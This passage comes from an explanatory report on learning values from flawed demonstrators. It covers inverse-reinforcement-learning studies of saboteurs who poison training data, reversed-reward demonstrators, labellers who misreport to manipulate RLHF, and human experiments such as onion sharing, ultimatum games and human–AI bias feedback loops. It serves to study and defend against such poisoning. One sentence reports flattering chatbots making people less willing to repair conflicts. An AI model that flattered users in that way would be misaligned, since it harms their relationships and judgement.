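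The program did less well on a simulated road network based on Shanghai's, where the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. One simulated driver weighted these at 0, 0.33 and 0.67, and the program estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These estimates still led to the same routes, because faster roads also tend to use less fuel. The estimated weights gave the wrong answer in about 5% of comparisons between randomly chosen trips.

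Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone means the same thing by each value, and they don't allow negative weights. If "Bob's welfare" were one of the values, the lowest weight the program could assign it for Ann would be zero, meaning indifference, even if she hated him. Allowing negative weights would fix that but not the problem with correlated values, which also affects λ. If Ann and Bob share a car and always want the same route, her driving looks the same whether she is generous or selfish, so an error in the estimate of λ will show only when one of them needs to go somewhere else.

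## Simulations with malicious and deceptive demonstrators

The hostile chefs in the simulated kitchen got in each other's way, but they weren't trying to mislead the program learning from them. Other researchers have mixed bad demonstrators with good ones, without labelling which were which, and measured how much worse the program learned.

### Saboteurs among experts

In *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, the master's thesis from Waterloo, Alipanah tests *maximum-entropy IRL*, which applies the noisy-choice model to whole runs through a task. The program describes each run by its features, such as how many steps the demonstrator spent at the goal or on dangerous ground. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and that

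P(run) is proportional to exp(w · features of the run)

where w is the list of weights. To find w, the program compares the average features in the record with the averages its current weights predict. If the demonstrators spend 6 steps at the goal on average and the weights predict 4, it raises the weight on being at the goal. It stops when the averages match.

Alipanah used two small grid worlds. In CliffWorld, an agent has 10 steps to reach a goal by walking past a cliff. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for stepping onto the cliff and −1 for every step. In Four Rooms, the agent has 50 steps to reach a goal through narrow doorways. It receives 1 for reaching the goal, −3 for stepping onto the single hazardous square and −1 for every step.

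Each dataset contained 1,000 runs. Most came from a noisy expert, and a share δ came either from a saboteur or, as a control, from an agent that acted at random. Both the saboteurs and the random agents had to keep their average features within a distance ε of the expert's, so that their runs would look plausible. After the program had inferred a reward function, Alipanah trained a new agent on it and scored the agent by the true reward. Alipanah calls the saboteurs malicious, but in this report's terms they are deceptive.

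In CliffWorld, 10% sabotaged data did about as much damage as 50% random data. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), a conference poster on the same work, reports that 10% sabotaged data lowered returns by about 10 units, as much as one extra step onto the cliff in every run. Saboteurs who had to stay very close to the expert did little harm, even in large numbers. Returns in Four Rooms held up much better and fell badly only when both δ and ε were near the top of their ranges.

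Alipanah suggests that Four Rooms was more robust because it has more states, longer runs and milder penalties. The two worlds differ in all these ways at once, so the experiments can't show which difference matters most.

### Why a small share can do so much damage

A short calculation in the thesis explains most of the pattern. If the learned policy reproduces the average features of the mixed data, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, then

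value of learned policy = (1 − δ) × expert's value + δ × saboteur's value

In the CliffWorld graphs, the expert's value is about 16. With the loosest limit on ε, a policy learned entirely from saboteurs is worth about −80. A 10% share should therefore give

0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−80) = 6.4

which is a loss of 9.6, close to the 10 units on the poster. For half the data to do the same damage at random, the random runs would have to be worth about −3. On this account, a saboteur does more harm than a random agent only because the saboteur's runs are worse by the true reward. The demonstrator's motive makes no difference, and a well-meaning person whose runs were equally bad would do equal harm.

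The calculation also puts an upper bound on the damage. If a saboteur's average features are within ε of the expert's, the saboteur's value can be at most ε × |w*| below the expert's, where |w*| is the length of the vector of true weights. The learner therefore loses at most δ × ε × |w*|. This fits Alipanah and Pant's observation that returns fell almost linearly as either δ or ε rose. The bound also suggests that anyone with a small set of trusted demonstrations could limit sabotage by rejecting contributors whose average behaviour is far from the average in that set.

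The match isn't exact. If 10% sabotaged data does as much harm as 50% random data, each sabotaged run should do five times as much harm as a random one, but elsewhere Alipanah puts the ratio for equal shares at up to three. The final agent also came from a separate round of training, which may not reproduce the average features. For example, suppose 90 demonstrators turn right at a fork and 10 saboteurs turn left. A noisy policy fitted to them turns left 10% of the time. An agent that maximises the inferred reward always turns right, because that reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.2 higher for turning right. This agent ignores saboteurs while they are a minority but always follows them once they are the majority.

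In these experiments, Alipanah assumes that the saboteurs know how the world works, what the true reward is and how the expert behaves, but can't change the learning algorithm. The results therefore describe a worst case, and a saboteur with only partial knowledge would find it harder to do as much damage. The experiments also cover only small worlds and one kind of IRL.

Alipanah also tried to detect the saboteurs with a neural network that compresses each run into a short list of numbers. In plots of these numbers, the expert and sabotaged runs formed clearly separate groups in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld, so detection was harder in the world where sabotage did more damage. The Four Rooms plots also included saboteurs with ε as high as 300, ten times the largest value in the damage experiments, and these would be much easier to spot.

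### Demonstrators who want the opposite

Koev (2024), in *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft, defines malice much more simply. A malicious demonstrator's reward function is the exact negative of the task's:

R_mal = −R

Koev trained demonstrators on these reversed rewards in two versions of a spacecraft-landing game and in a grid world where an agent collects gold and a gem while avoiding dragons. In the grid world, the malicious demonstrator walks onto a dragon's square and stays there until the dragon kills it. Unlike Alipanah's saboteurs, it does not pretend to be an expert.

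The learner used *adversarial IRL*, which trains two neural networks against each other. One acts in the world, and the other learns a reward function by being trained to distinguish the first network's runs from the demonstrators'. In all three tasks, learners trained on 10% malicious data matched a control trained on none, while those trained on 25% or 50% failed to learn the task.

Koev concludes that malicious demonstrations had a great impact even when they were only a small portion of the data, but the smallest portion tested had no visible effect. The conclusion holds only if a quarter of the data counts as small. A poster on the study by Koev, Cavalcante Siebert and Mone has the same mismatch between its graph and its conclusion.

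Koev trained each learner only once, so some of the results may be due to chance. In a separate test, half the demonstrators approached the landing pad from the left and half from the right, and the learner scored 274, compared with 264 for the control. With a 40:60 split the score fell to 180, but with 25:75 it was 215. There is no obvious reason for the middle split to do worst, and Koev suggests that the random starting conditions may explain it. They could also explain the good scores with 10% malicious data.

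Still, the result is strikingly different from Waterloo's. If the learned policy were a 90:10 mixture, its performance should have fallen by a tenth of the gap between landing a spacecraft and crashing it on purpose, a drop that would be hard to miss. Adversarial IRL may behave more like the agent that follows the majority at the fork, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. Neither study supports a general rule about what share of bad data is safe.

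### Good demonstrators with different goals

Koev's tests of demonstrators with conflicting goals are at least as relevant to value learning as those with malicious demonstrators, because most people who disagree are not malicious. In one version of the landing game, some demonstrators tried to spare the main engine and others the side engines. The learners landed about as well as the control and used a mixture of both kinds of engine, which Koev describes as averaging the two goals.

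In the grid world, the control collected both the gold and the gem and scored 1.8 out of a possible 2. When half the demonstrators fetched only the gold and half only the gem, the learner fetched just one of the two and scored 1.0, rather than averaging the demonstrators' preferences. Koev found that it had inferred a positive reward for gold and a negative one for the gem, although none of the demonstrators disliked the gem and half wanted only that. A machine that learned from two groups of people in this way could conclude that something one group values is bad.

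In a later thesis, Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, looked for a way to control which goal the learner adopts. The demonstrators were simulated drivers at a junction without traffic lights. Each driver's reward was

cos α × own progress + sin α × effect on other drivers

where the second term rewards giving way and penalises making others brake. The ratio of the two weights, tan α, plays roughly the role of λ. At 0° the driver is self-interested, and at 45° both terms count equally. At 90° the driver gives no weight at all to getting across, which is a more extreme form of altruism than λ = 1.

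A learner trained on equal numbers of all three kinds of driver, with no further guidance, became hesitant and spent about half its time stopped. Koev then added a penalty for inferring rewards that differed from a target angle chosen by the designer. The same data now produced very different drivers:

| Driver | Collided | Got across | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested demonstrator | 29% | 70% | 1% |
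| Equal-weight demonstrator | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Fully altruistic demonstrator | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Learner with no target | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| Learner with target 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| Learner with target 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
| Learner with target 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The fully altruistic demonstrators show that kind people are not necessarily the best ones to copy. They never got across, and they collided as often as the self-interested drivers. The learner with the altruistic target was safer mainly because it hardly moved. A machine that learned to drive only from people who never put themselves first would be of little use to its passengers and might not benefit other drivers either.

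The target changed the learner's behaviour in the intended direction. Koev also argues that the learner with the 45° target combined driving skill from the whole dataset with the chosen attitude to others, because it collided less often than the equal-weight demonstrators. However, the rates were 23% ± 2.5 and 25% ± 1.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The method also requires someone to define what counts as progress and as a good effect on others. As in the kitchen tests, the designer decides how much other people matter.

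Koev planned to add malicious drivers but ran out of time. The results therefore show that a designer can choose between several ordinary motives, but they don't show whether the target would protect the learner from people trying to make it crash.

### Bad examples marked as bad

In these experiments, the learner had to treat every run as an example of what to do. Bad runs can be useful if someone marks them as failures. Suppose experts in CliffWorld never step onto the cliff, while a bad demonstrator does so 3 times per run. If 10% of the runs are bad and unmarked, maximum-entropy IRL looks for a reward function that produces an average of 0.3 steps onto the cliff per run. If the bad runs are marked, the learner can instead look for a reward function that makes such runs unlikely.

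Marked failures can also give the program information that expert demonstrations don't. Experts who stay away from the cliff might be avoiding danger, or the cliff might not be on their way. A failed run that goes over the edge helps to distinguish these explanations. Under Koev's definition of malice, in which the demonstrator's reward is −R, marking would in principle be enough to turn the worst data into some of the best, because the program could infer the demonstrator's reward and reverse its sign.

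Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson proposed one of several early versions of this idea, IRL from failure, in 2016. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) list it among methods that need direct access to some expert demonstrations, so someone still has to identify the good demonstrators.

Learning from rankings doesn't require any experts, only someone who can say which of two runs is better. Brown, Goo and colleagues used ranked demonstrations in 2019 to try to outperform the demonstrators. This is possible because the program can apply the noisy-choice model to the judge's choices between whole runs. Suppose three clumsy walkers pass the cliff at distances of 0, 1 and 2 squares, and a judge ranks the farthest run best and the closest worst. The program can infer that distance is good and plan a path 3 squares away, which none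 of the walkers took. But it can also plan too long a detour, because every extra step carries a penalty and these three runs don't show when a longer detour stops being worthwhile. A malicious judge could also reverse the ranking, so the method requires trust in the judge instead of the demonstrators.

A third approach estimates each demonstrator's skill without using marks. Beliaev and colleagues did this for imitation in 2022, and Beliaev and Pedarsani extended the idea to IRL. A simple example using the noisy-choice model shows how it could work. If the safe path is worth 1 unit more than the risky one, someone who takes the safe path 90% of the time has β = ln 9, or about 2.2. Someone who takes it half the time has β = 0, and the program can largely ignore their choices. A saboteur who takes it only 10% of the time has β = −2.2.

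If the program allows only positive values of β, it can do no better than set the saboteur's β to 0 and learn nothing from them. The saboteur's runs become as informative as an expert's if it allows negative values. But Armstrong and Mindermann's minus-sign argument applies here too, so the program has to assume that most demonstrators mean well. A single skill level per person would also poorly describe a saboteur who acts like an expert except at a few critical moments.

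### Repairing faulty demonstrations

More recent methods try to save the useful parts of a bad record of demonstrations. Kim and colleagues combined the records of demonstrators who each knew about only one portal. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) instead repairs individual entries.

Their method first compresses the states and actions in the record and looks for entries that are isolated compared with their neighbours. Comparing each entry only with its neighbours matters because some rare actions are essential, such as closing a robot arm's gripper on an object. The method treats the least suspicious half of the data as clean and learns from it which states and actions go together. It then replaces a suspicious action with one that fits the recorded state, or a suspicious state with one that fits the recorded action.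 A standard imitation method can learn from the repaired record.

Chen and colleagues report that their method did better than existing ones on all their tasks, which involved robot arms, a robotic hand and simulated walking. It also did better under several kinds of noise, including errors biased in one direction. This is good evidence that throwing out faulty demonstrations wastes information.

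The errors in their main set-up come from things like faulty sensors and affect states and actions independently, so one can help repair the other. A saboteur can perform the wrong action on purpose, and the recorded states will match it perfectly. The method also assumes that at least half the data is clean, which is reasonable for sensors but risky for an open website where one person can contribute under many names.

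### People who misreport to get their way

A deceptive person may mislead the learner for reasons other than making it fail. The Waterloo thesis describes research on radar systems that sometimes act less effectively than they could so that an observer can't work out their goal. The office worker drinks extra coffee in front of the robot to get more coffee later.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same temptation in RLHF. The program infers a separate reward function for each labeller, a person who gives feedback, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward. A labeller can answer as if they had a different reward function whenever that gets them a better result. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by doing this.

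One of their examples has two labellers, here Ann and Bob, and two options:

| Option | Ann gets | Bob gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both answer honestly, the program picks A. Now suppose Ann, who doesn't care about Bob either way, answers as if she wanted him to do badly and valued each option at her own reward minus his. She appears to value A at 0 and B at 0.75. With Bob's honest answers, the totals are 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the program picks B. Ann gains 0.25 and Bob loses 0.5.

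The program infers that Ann has λ = −1, although her real λ is 0. Self-interest can therefore look like malice when people know that a machine is learning from them. Setting negative values of λ to zero would undo this lie, because the program would go back to counting only Ann's own reward. But she could exaggerate instead. If she answers as if everything mattered three times as much to her, the program values A at 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and B at 2.25, so it again chooses B, and Ann doesn't appear malicious. The program could put everyone's answers on the same scale, but it would then also ignore real differences in how much people care.

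Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences can be manipulated in this way. One maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward, and the other maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. With the first method, a single dishonest labeller can in the worst case reduce the group's average reward to close to zero, even though nearly the highest possible average was achievable.

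### The price of honest answers

Making a method strategyproof can lower the reward it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k labellers and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average reward, however much data it has.

The proof treats the labellers as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, a voting rule that never rewards lying must either always pick one particular voter's favourite or always choose between the same two options. If the rule always picks Ann's favourite, that option may give her 1 and the other nine people nothing, for an average of 0.1, even when her second choice would have given all ten nearly 1. If the rule always chooses between the same two options, both may be almost worthless to everyone.

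This is a worst case, and stronger assumptions allow a better result. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the labellers' weights on each feature instead of the average, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose a building committee is considering a wheelchair ramp. Two members mildly dislike it, with a weight of −1 each, and the third needs it and has a weight of 9. The median is −1, and it stays −1 even if the third member claims a weight of 900. The other two also gain nothing by exaggerating their dislike.

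But the committee also doesn't build the ramp, although the total weight is +7. The median doesn't account for how strongly anyone feels, which protects people from someone who exaggerates but also hurts people with an honest and urgent need.

The method also assumes that the machine can adjust each feature independently. This isn't true of Ann and Bob's two options, where the only way to give Ann more is to give Bob less. It also isn't true of many real conflicts, which are over things that people can't both have. If the machine could set Ann's and Bob's rewards separately, it could satisfy both of them, and Ann would have no reason to lie.

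When the assumption holds, the most that a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each person makes. Four times as many comparisons halve the temptation. If everyone is honest, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the options. The first part comes from using the median, and it shrinks as the group grows only if the median approaches the average. It would not in a large group where a third of the members needed the ramp as badly as the third committee member. The second part grows with the number of labellers, so doubling the group means that each person has to make four times as many comparisons to keep it the same. Other researchers have proposed paying labellers in ways that make honesty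 worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many applications.

A strategyproof method also does nothing about people who report their malice honestly. Suppose one feature is Bob's welfare. Bob gives it a weight of 1, and two other labellers who mildly dislike him truthfully give it −0.1 each. A machine that sums the weights gets 0.8 and helps Bob, but one that takes the median gets −0.1 and works against him. Two such labellers are enough to turn the machine against Bob under the median, whereas eleven would be needed under a sum. Setting their negative weights to zero would raise the median only to 0, so the machine would then give his welfare no weight.

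## Experiments with people

The demonstrators in the simulations were programs that followed formulas their designers had chosen. People don't follow set formulas, and their behaviour can change when somebody helps them or when they know a machine is learning from them.

### Giving away onions

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 300 adults in the United States to play a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game that Villin and Dimitrakakis also adapted. Of the participants, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Players had 60 seconds to make as much onion soup as they could. Each bowl required three onions and earned 10 points. In the first round, the player's onions were close to the stove, but the cook in the next kitchen had to walk a long way to fetch any. The player could leave an onion for this neighbour on a square between the two kitchens,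 called the cooperation bridge, but this took time and so reduced the player's score. Unknown to the participants, the neighbour was a bot, which called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

Oliveira and colleagues expected Latino participants to share more than White participants, because earlier research describes Latino Americans as more collectivist on average than White Americans. They did, giving away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants. Sharing varied much more within each group than between the groups, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a Cohen's d of 0.40 for the gap. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

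Players from the main recruitment site received $2 for about ten minutes, however much soup they delivered, so sharing did not reduce their pay. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might have been different if sharing had cost money.

### One reward function per group

The training data came from the first round only. Oliveira and colleagues cut each game into traces, which begin when a player picks up an onion and end when the player puts it in their own pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 ended at the bridge. The researchers trained one agent on the Latino players' traces and another on the White players' traces. For comparison, they also trained a "fully altruistic" agent on only the traces that ended at the bridge, and a "non-altruistic" agent on only the others.

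The method was maximum-entropy IRL, as in the Waterloo thesis, but with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. The network computes a reward from 18 numbers that describe the situation, such as the agent's position relative to the stove and whether the other cook has an onion. Training adjusts the network until an agent that maximises this reward visits each situation about as often as the people did.

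To compare the four reward functions, Oliveira and colleagues took paths that players had walked to the bridge and to the pot. They scaled the reward at each step to lie between 0 and 1, and calculated

average reward of a path = sum of the scaled rewards ÷ number of steps

sharing ratio = average reward of the path to the bridge ÷ average reward of the path to the pot

If the path to the bridge averages 0.4 and the path to the pot averages 0.8, for example, the sharing ratio is 0.5. The table shows how the agents ranked, along with the value each one learned to place on the other cook having an onion, on a scale where onions in the agent's own pot are worth 1:

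| Agent | Value of the other cook having an onion | Rank by sharing ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fully altruistic | 1 | Highest |
| Trained on Latino players | 0.27 | Second |
| Trained on White players | 0.08 | Third |
| Non-altruistic | 0 | Lowest |

The non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero because some things that earn reward, such as holding an onion, occur on both paths. The ratio also averages over steps, which leaves out how long each path takes, so it doesn't measure how many onions an agent would give away. The University of Washington (2025), where most of the researchers work, reports that the agent trained on Latino players gave away more onions when it played.

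The values in the middle column can't be read as altruism levels, because players may share for reasons other than goodwill. A player might use the bridge out of curiosity, to stop the calls for help, or because they assume the game rewards teamwork. Each of these motives would raise the value that the program assigns to the other cook having an onion. Separating them from goodwill would require something like the altruism-level model, with records of the same players alongside different partners.

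### From onions to money

Oliveira and colleagues first tested the learned reward functions, without further training, in six new kitchens where helping took more or less effort than before. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher sharing ratio in all of them. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the kitchens where reaching the bridge took fewer steps than reaching the pot.

Oliveira and colleagues then moved the agents to a game about money. The agent starts with 5 units and a poorer partner starts with 2. At every step, each pays 1 or 2 units in expenses. Every six to ten steps, the agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the partner receives 2. The agent can give away 1 unit per step or keep what it has. It gets a reward of 1 when it has money and a reward of w when the partner does, and it loses 1 when its own balance reaches zero. They set w to the values in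 the table. Over 100 episodes of 100 steps each, the agent with w = 0.27 donated more often than the agent with w = 0.08. Both agents tended to give when they had plenty of money and the partner had none.

This result follows largely from the set-up. Suppose a gift gives the partner one more step with money, which is worth w to the agent. If the agent later runs short because of the gift, it loses at most 2 (the missing reward of 1 plus the penalty of 1). Ignoring delays, giving is worthwhile whenever the chance of running short is below w/2, which is 13.5% for one agent and 4% for the other, so the agent with the larger w will give more.

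The harder part of generalizing is recognising that money matters in the second game in the way that onions did in the first. The agents did not do this. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the link by hand, and they leave learning such links to future research. They also suggest having Latino and White people play the donation game. If the people didn't differ as the agents did, the agents would have learned something about how each group plays Overcooked but not much about its values.

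### Taking on values and taking account of them

Oliveira and colleagues designed these agents to act as their group does. They compare the process to a child absorbing the values of its community, and they judged each reward function by how closely the resulting agent's behaviour matched the players'. In Russell's terms, the agents are like robots that want the coffee themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a program can acquire a group's average level of generosity, but it doesn't test whether a program can understand people's values and then set them aside.

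The non-altruistic agent is most like a machine with bad teachers, and it learned to place no value on whether the other cook had an onion. An assistance machine could use the same data to help a player make soup without adopting the player's indifference to the other cook.

Oliveira and colleagues write that an AI system that learns from a community could pick up its stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination, as children do. They suggest using filters based on the law or the principles of the society in which the system operates to check its inputs during learning and its outputs afterwards. Like the filters for ill will, these would have to come from outside the demonstrations, and a filter based on discriminatory laws would let discrimination through.

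Using a single reward function per group also hides differences within the group. In both groups, the standard deviation of the number of onions shared was larger than the average. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, a minority of players must have shared much more than the rest. An agent that matches the average may therefore resemble few of the people it learned from.

### Two samples are not two cultures

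Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that a company could fine-tune a model to learn a specific culture's values before deploying it there. The evidence for this is one behaviour in one game, played by 300 people who signed up on research websites. All of them lived in the United States, and their average age was about 30. "Latino" covered anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there, a group with very little else in common.

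Even within the sample, a person's group is a weak predictor of how they will play. The published statistics imply that it accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing. According to *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, gender, age, race and politics together explain only 8%. Watching someone play for a minute or two would give a machine much better evidence about that person than knowing their ethnicity.

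Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White ones, and in the first round men shared more than women. Latino participants still shared more after Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics. But the IRL program learned from the raw traces, without these controls, so some of the difference between the two agents may reflect the proportion of men in each group.

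By the third round, a few minutes later, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Context can change behaviour too. Oliveira and colleagues cite an experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. An agent trained on only one version of the game would give a misleading picture of how these men treat each other.

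Developers who label an agent "Latino" or "White" may therefore automate a stereotype, possibly a flattering one. Language models already "stereotype the moral values of non-Western populations in predictable ways", according to research described in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*.

### A minute of help

In the second round of the onion game, the players moved to the kitchen with the long walk. Oliveira and colleagues randomly assigned half of them a bot that left onions on the bridge and the other half a bot that never shared. Everyone then returned to the easier kitchen for a third round.

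In the third round, the players who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as in the first. Those who had received none shared about as much as before. Both groups had spent a round at a disadvantage, so the increase came from receiving help rather than from being worse off for a minute. The effect size between the first and third rounds was fairly small (d = 0.28) because people varied so much.

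The reason for the change is less clear. Players might have felt grateful, decided that sharing was normal in this game, or learned what the bridge was for. Oliveira and colleagues did not ask players about their beliefs or intentions. They also followed the change for only one 60-second round, so it may not have lasted.

Still, a minute of help roughly doubled sharing, while the first-round gap between the two ethnic groups was a factor of about 1.7. A program that treats generosity as a fixed trait would draw different conclusions about the same people depending on which round it observed. This is a particular problem for a helpful machine, because its help can change the values it is meant to learn. Most people would welcome the change in this case, but the machine's record of how someone behaved last month may no longer describe them.

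### Rejecting money to teach a machine

The onion players did not know that a program would learn from them. Researchers have used the ultimatum game to test what happens when people do know. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down low ones.

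In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) asked people to accept or reject offers to split a sum of money. They told some players that their choices would train an AI to make such offers, and told the others nothing about training. They ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). The players who thought they were training an AI rejected unfair offers more often, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

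Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) describe two experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Each participant responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. In the first experiment, with 213 people, those training an AI rejected more of the offers of $3 or less. The reported statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 0.36. There was no difference for offers of $4 or more.

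These participants expected to face the AI in a later session with larger bonuses, so they might have been trying to increase their own future earnings. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more of these offers than people who weren't training an AI. The implied values of d are about 0.7 for those training it for others and 0.6 for those training it for themselves.

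Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, distinguish two possible explanations. People may be responding intuitively to social norms, or they may be deliberately trying to maximise personal gain. People behaved this way even when they would never meet the AI, which suggests that personal gain is not the whole explanation. But they might have hoped that other participants were doing the same for them.

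Rejecting unfair offers to teach the AI fairness also cost participants very little. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 meant a 1 in 24 chance of losing 15 cents, or about 0.6 cents on average. In other experiments, people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake. The participants who were training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, which the others did not. Some of the effect could come from this reminder that they were being watched.

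These choices would mislead a program that assumed people acted only on how much they cared about each other. Under that assumption, accepting $2 from a partner who keeps $8 is worth 2 + 8λ and rejecting is worth 0, so rejecting is better only if λ is below −0.25. A program that fitted an altruism level to these decisions would record people as spiteful when they had given up money so that strangers would get fairer offers. If it then set negative values of λ to zero, it would discard the lesson those people were trying to teach.

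Whether their teaching makes the record better or worse depends on what the machine is for. A program meant to predict which offers people will accept in ordinary life would predict too many rejections. One meant to learn what people consider fair might do better with these choices than with everyday ones, but it would have to account for the fact that people were teaching it, and for what they thought it would learn. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would use their choices, so different people may have been teaching different lessons. Teaching fairness is also benign, but Treiman warned, according to WashU, that other people who train AI might have different agendas.

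### Habits that outlast the training

Treiman and colleagues later invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI this time. The people who had trained one before still rejected unfair offers more often. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become habitual, but people may instead have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or not entirely believed the new instructions. The study followed people for longer than the onion experiment did, but one later session is not enough to show a lasting change in anyone's values.

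If the change lasts, developers can't recover people's ordinary preferences just by turning off the training and observing them again. They would need a record of how people behaved before they knew about the machine, or a comparison group that never trained one.

### Small errors that come back larger

In those experiments, people changed because of what they thought a machine would learn. What a machine has already learned can also change people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this effect in experiments with 1,401 participants, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

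In an experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new sets as more sad. The same network made almost no such error when they trained it on the correct answers.

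The network amplified the bias because people's answers were unreliable, agreeing with the truth only 63% of the time. Suppose the answers were completely random, with 53% "sad" and 47% "happy". A program that answered at random in those proportions would match a person's answer 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the time. One that always answered "sad" would match 53% of the time, so training favours the more extreme program. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with this tilt, it did answer "sad" every time. When they added the same tilt to otherwise correct labels, its bias stayed at 3%. The agent at the fork in the road exaggerated a majority in a similar way.

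Fifty new people then did the task with the network as a partner. They answered first, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Working alone beforehand, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, the share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the sixth, about three-quarters of the way from their starting rate to the network's.

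Other groups of 50 saw answers from people, or saw answers under a false label. The table shows how much more often each group answered "sad" than it had when working alone, averaged over all six blocks:

| Where the answers came from | What participants were told | Rise in "sad" answers (percentage points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 | 0.84 |
| AI | Another person | 3.9 | 0.49 |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 0.29 |
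| People | Another person | 0.9 (not significant) | 0.10 |

The network influenced people more strongly, partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people trusted something labelled as an AI. That trust might ordinarily be sensible, since machines are often better than people at this kind of task.

A second task shows that the influence can also be good. In each trial, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm gave them correct answers, and another gave answers about 25 points too high. With the biased algorithm, people's own estimates rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 (d = 0.28). With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 (d = 0.32). The effects were larger in follow-ups with 50 people per algorithm, where each person worked with only one algorithm for five blocks. There was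 a bias of 5.0 points with the biased algorithm (d = 0.72) and a reduction in error of 3.6 points with the accurate one (d = 0.64). The 120 people in the main experiment thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally strong.

Judging sad faces and moving dots has little to do with values, but the third task, with 100 participants, was more relevant. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Participants picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces, before and after seeing some of these images for 1.5 seconds each. They chose White men 32% of the time before and 38% after. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase, and the difference between the two groups had a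 d of 0.46. Machines can also affect how people treat each other. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes an experiment in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair conflicts.

Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a feedback loop, but they tested only one round of it. They trained a network on people's answers and had it influence other people, but did not train a second network on those people's answers to see whether the bias would keep growing. It might, since a network trained on noisy answers that are 61% "sad" would start with a much larger bias than the first one did. But people working alone tended to lose their bias with practice, which would counteract this growth if they spent enough time without the network. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether the bias lasted beyond the experiment.

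## Experiments that train language models on bad examples

A language model first learns by imitation. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a program adjusts the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. If people reply to a certain kind of post with an insult one time in ten, the model predicts best when it gives insults a probability of 10%. This is behavioural cloning applied to writing, and no step infers why people wrote what they did. Developers then *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often again by imitation. RLHF does infer a reward function, but from people's comparisons of outputs, not from the text the model learned to continue.

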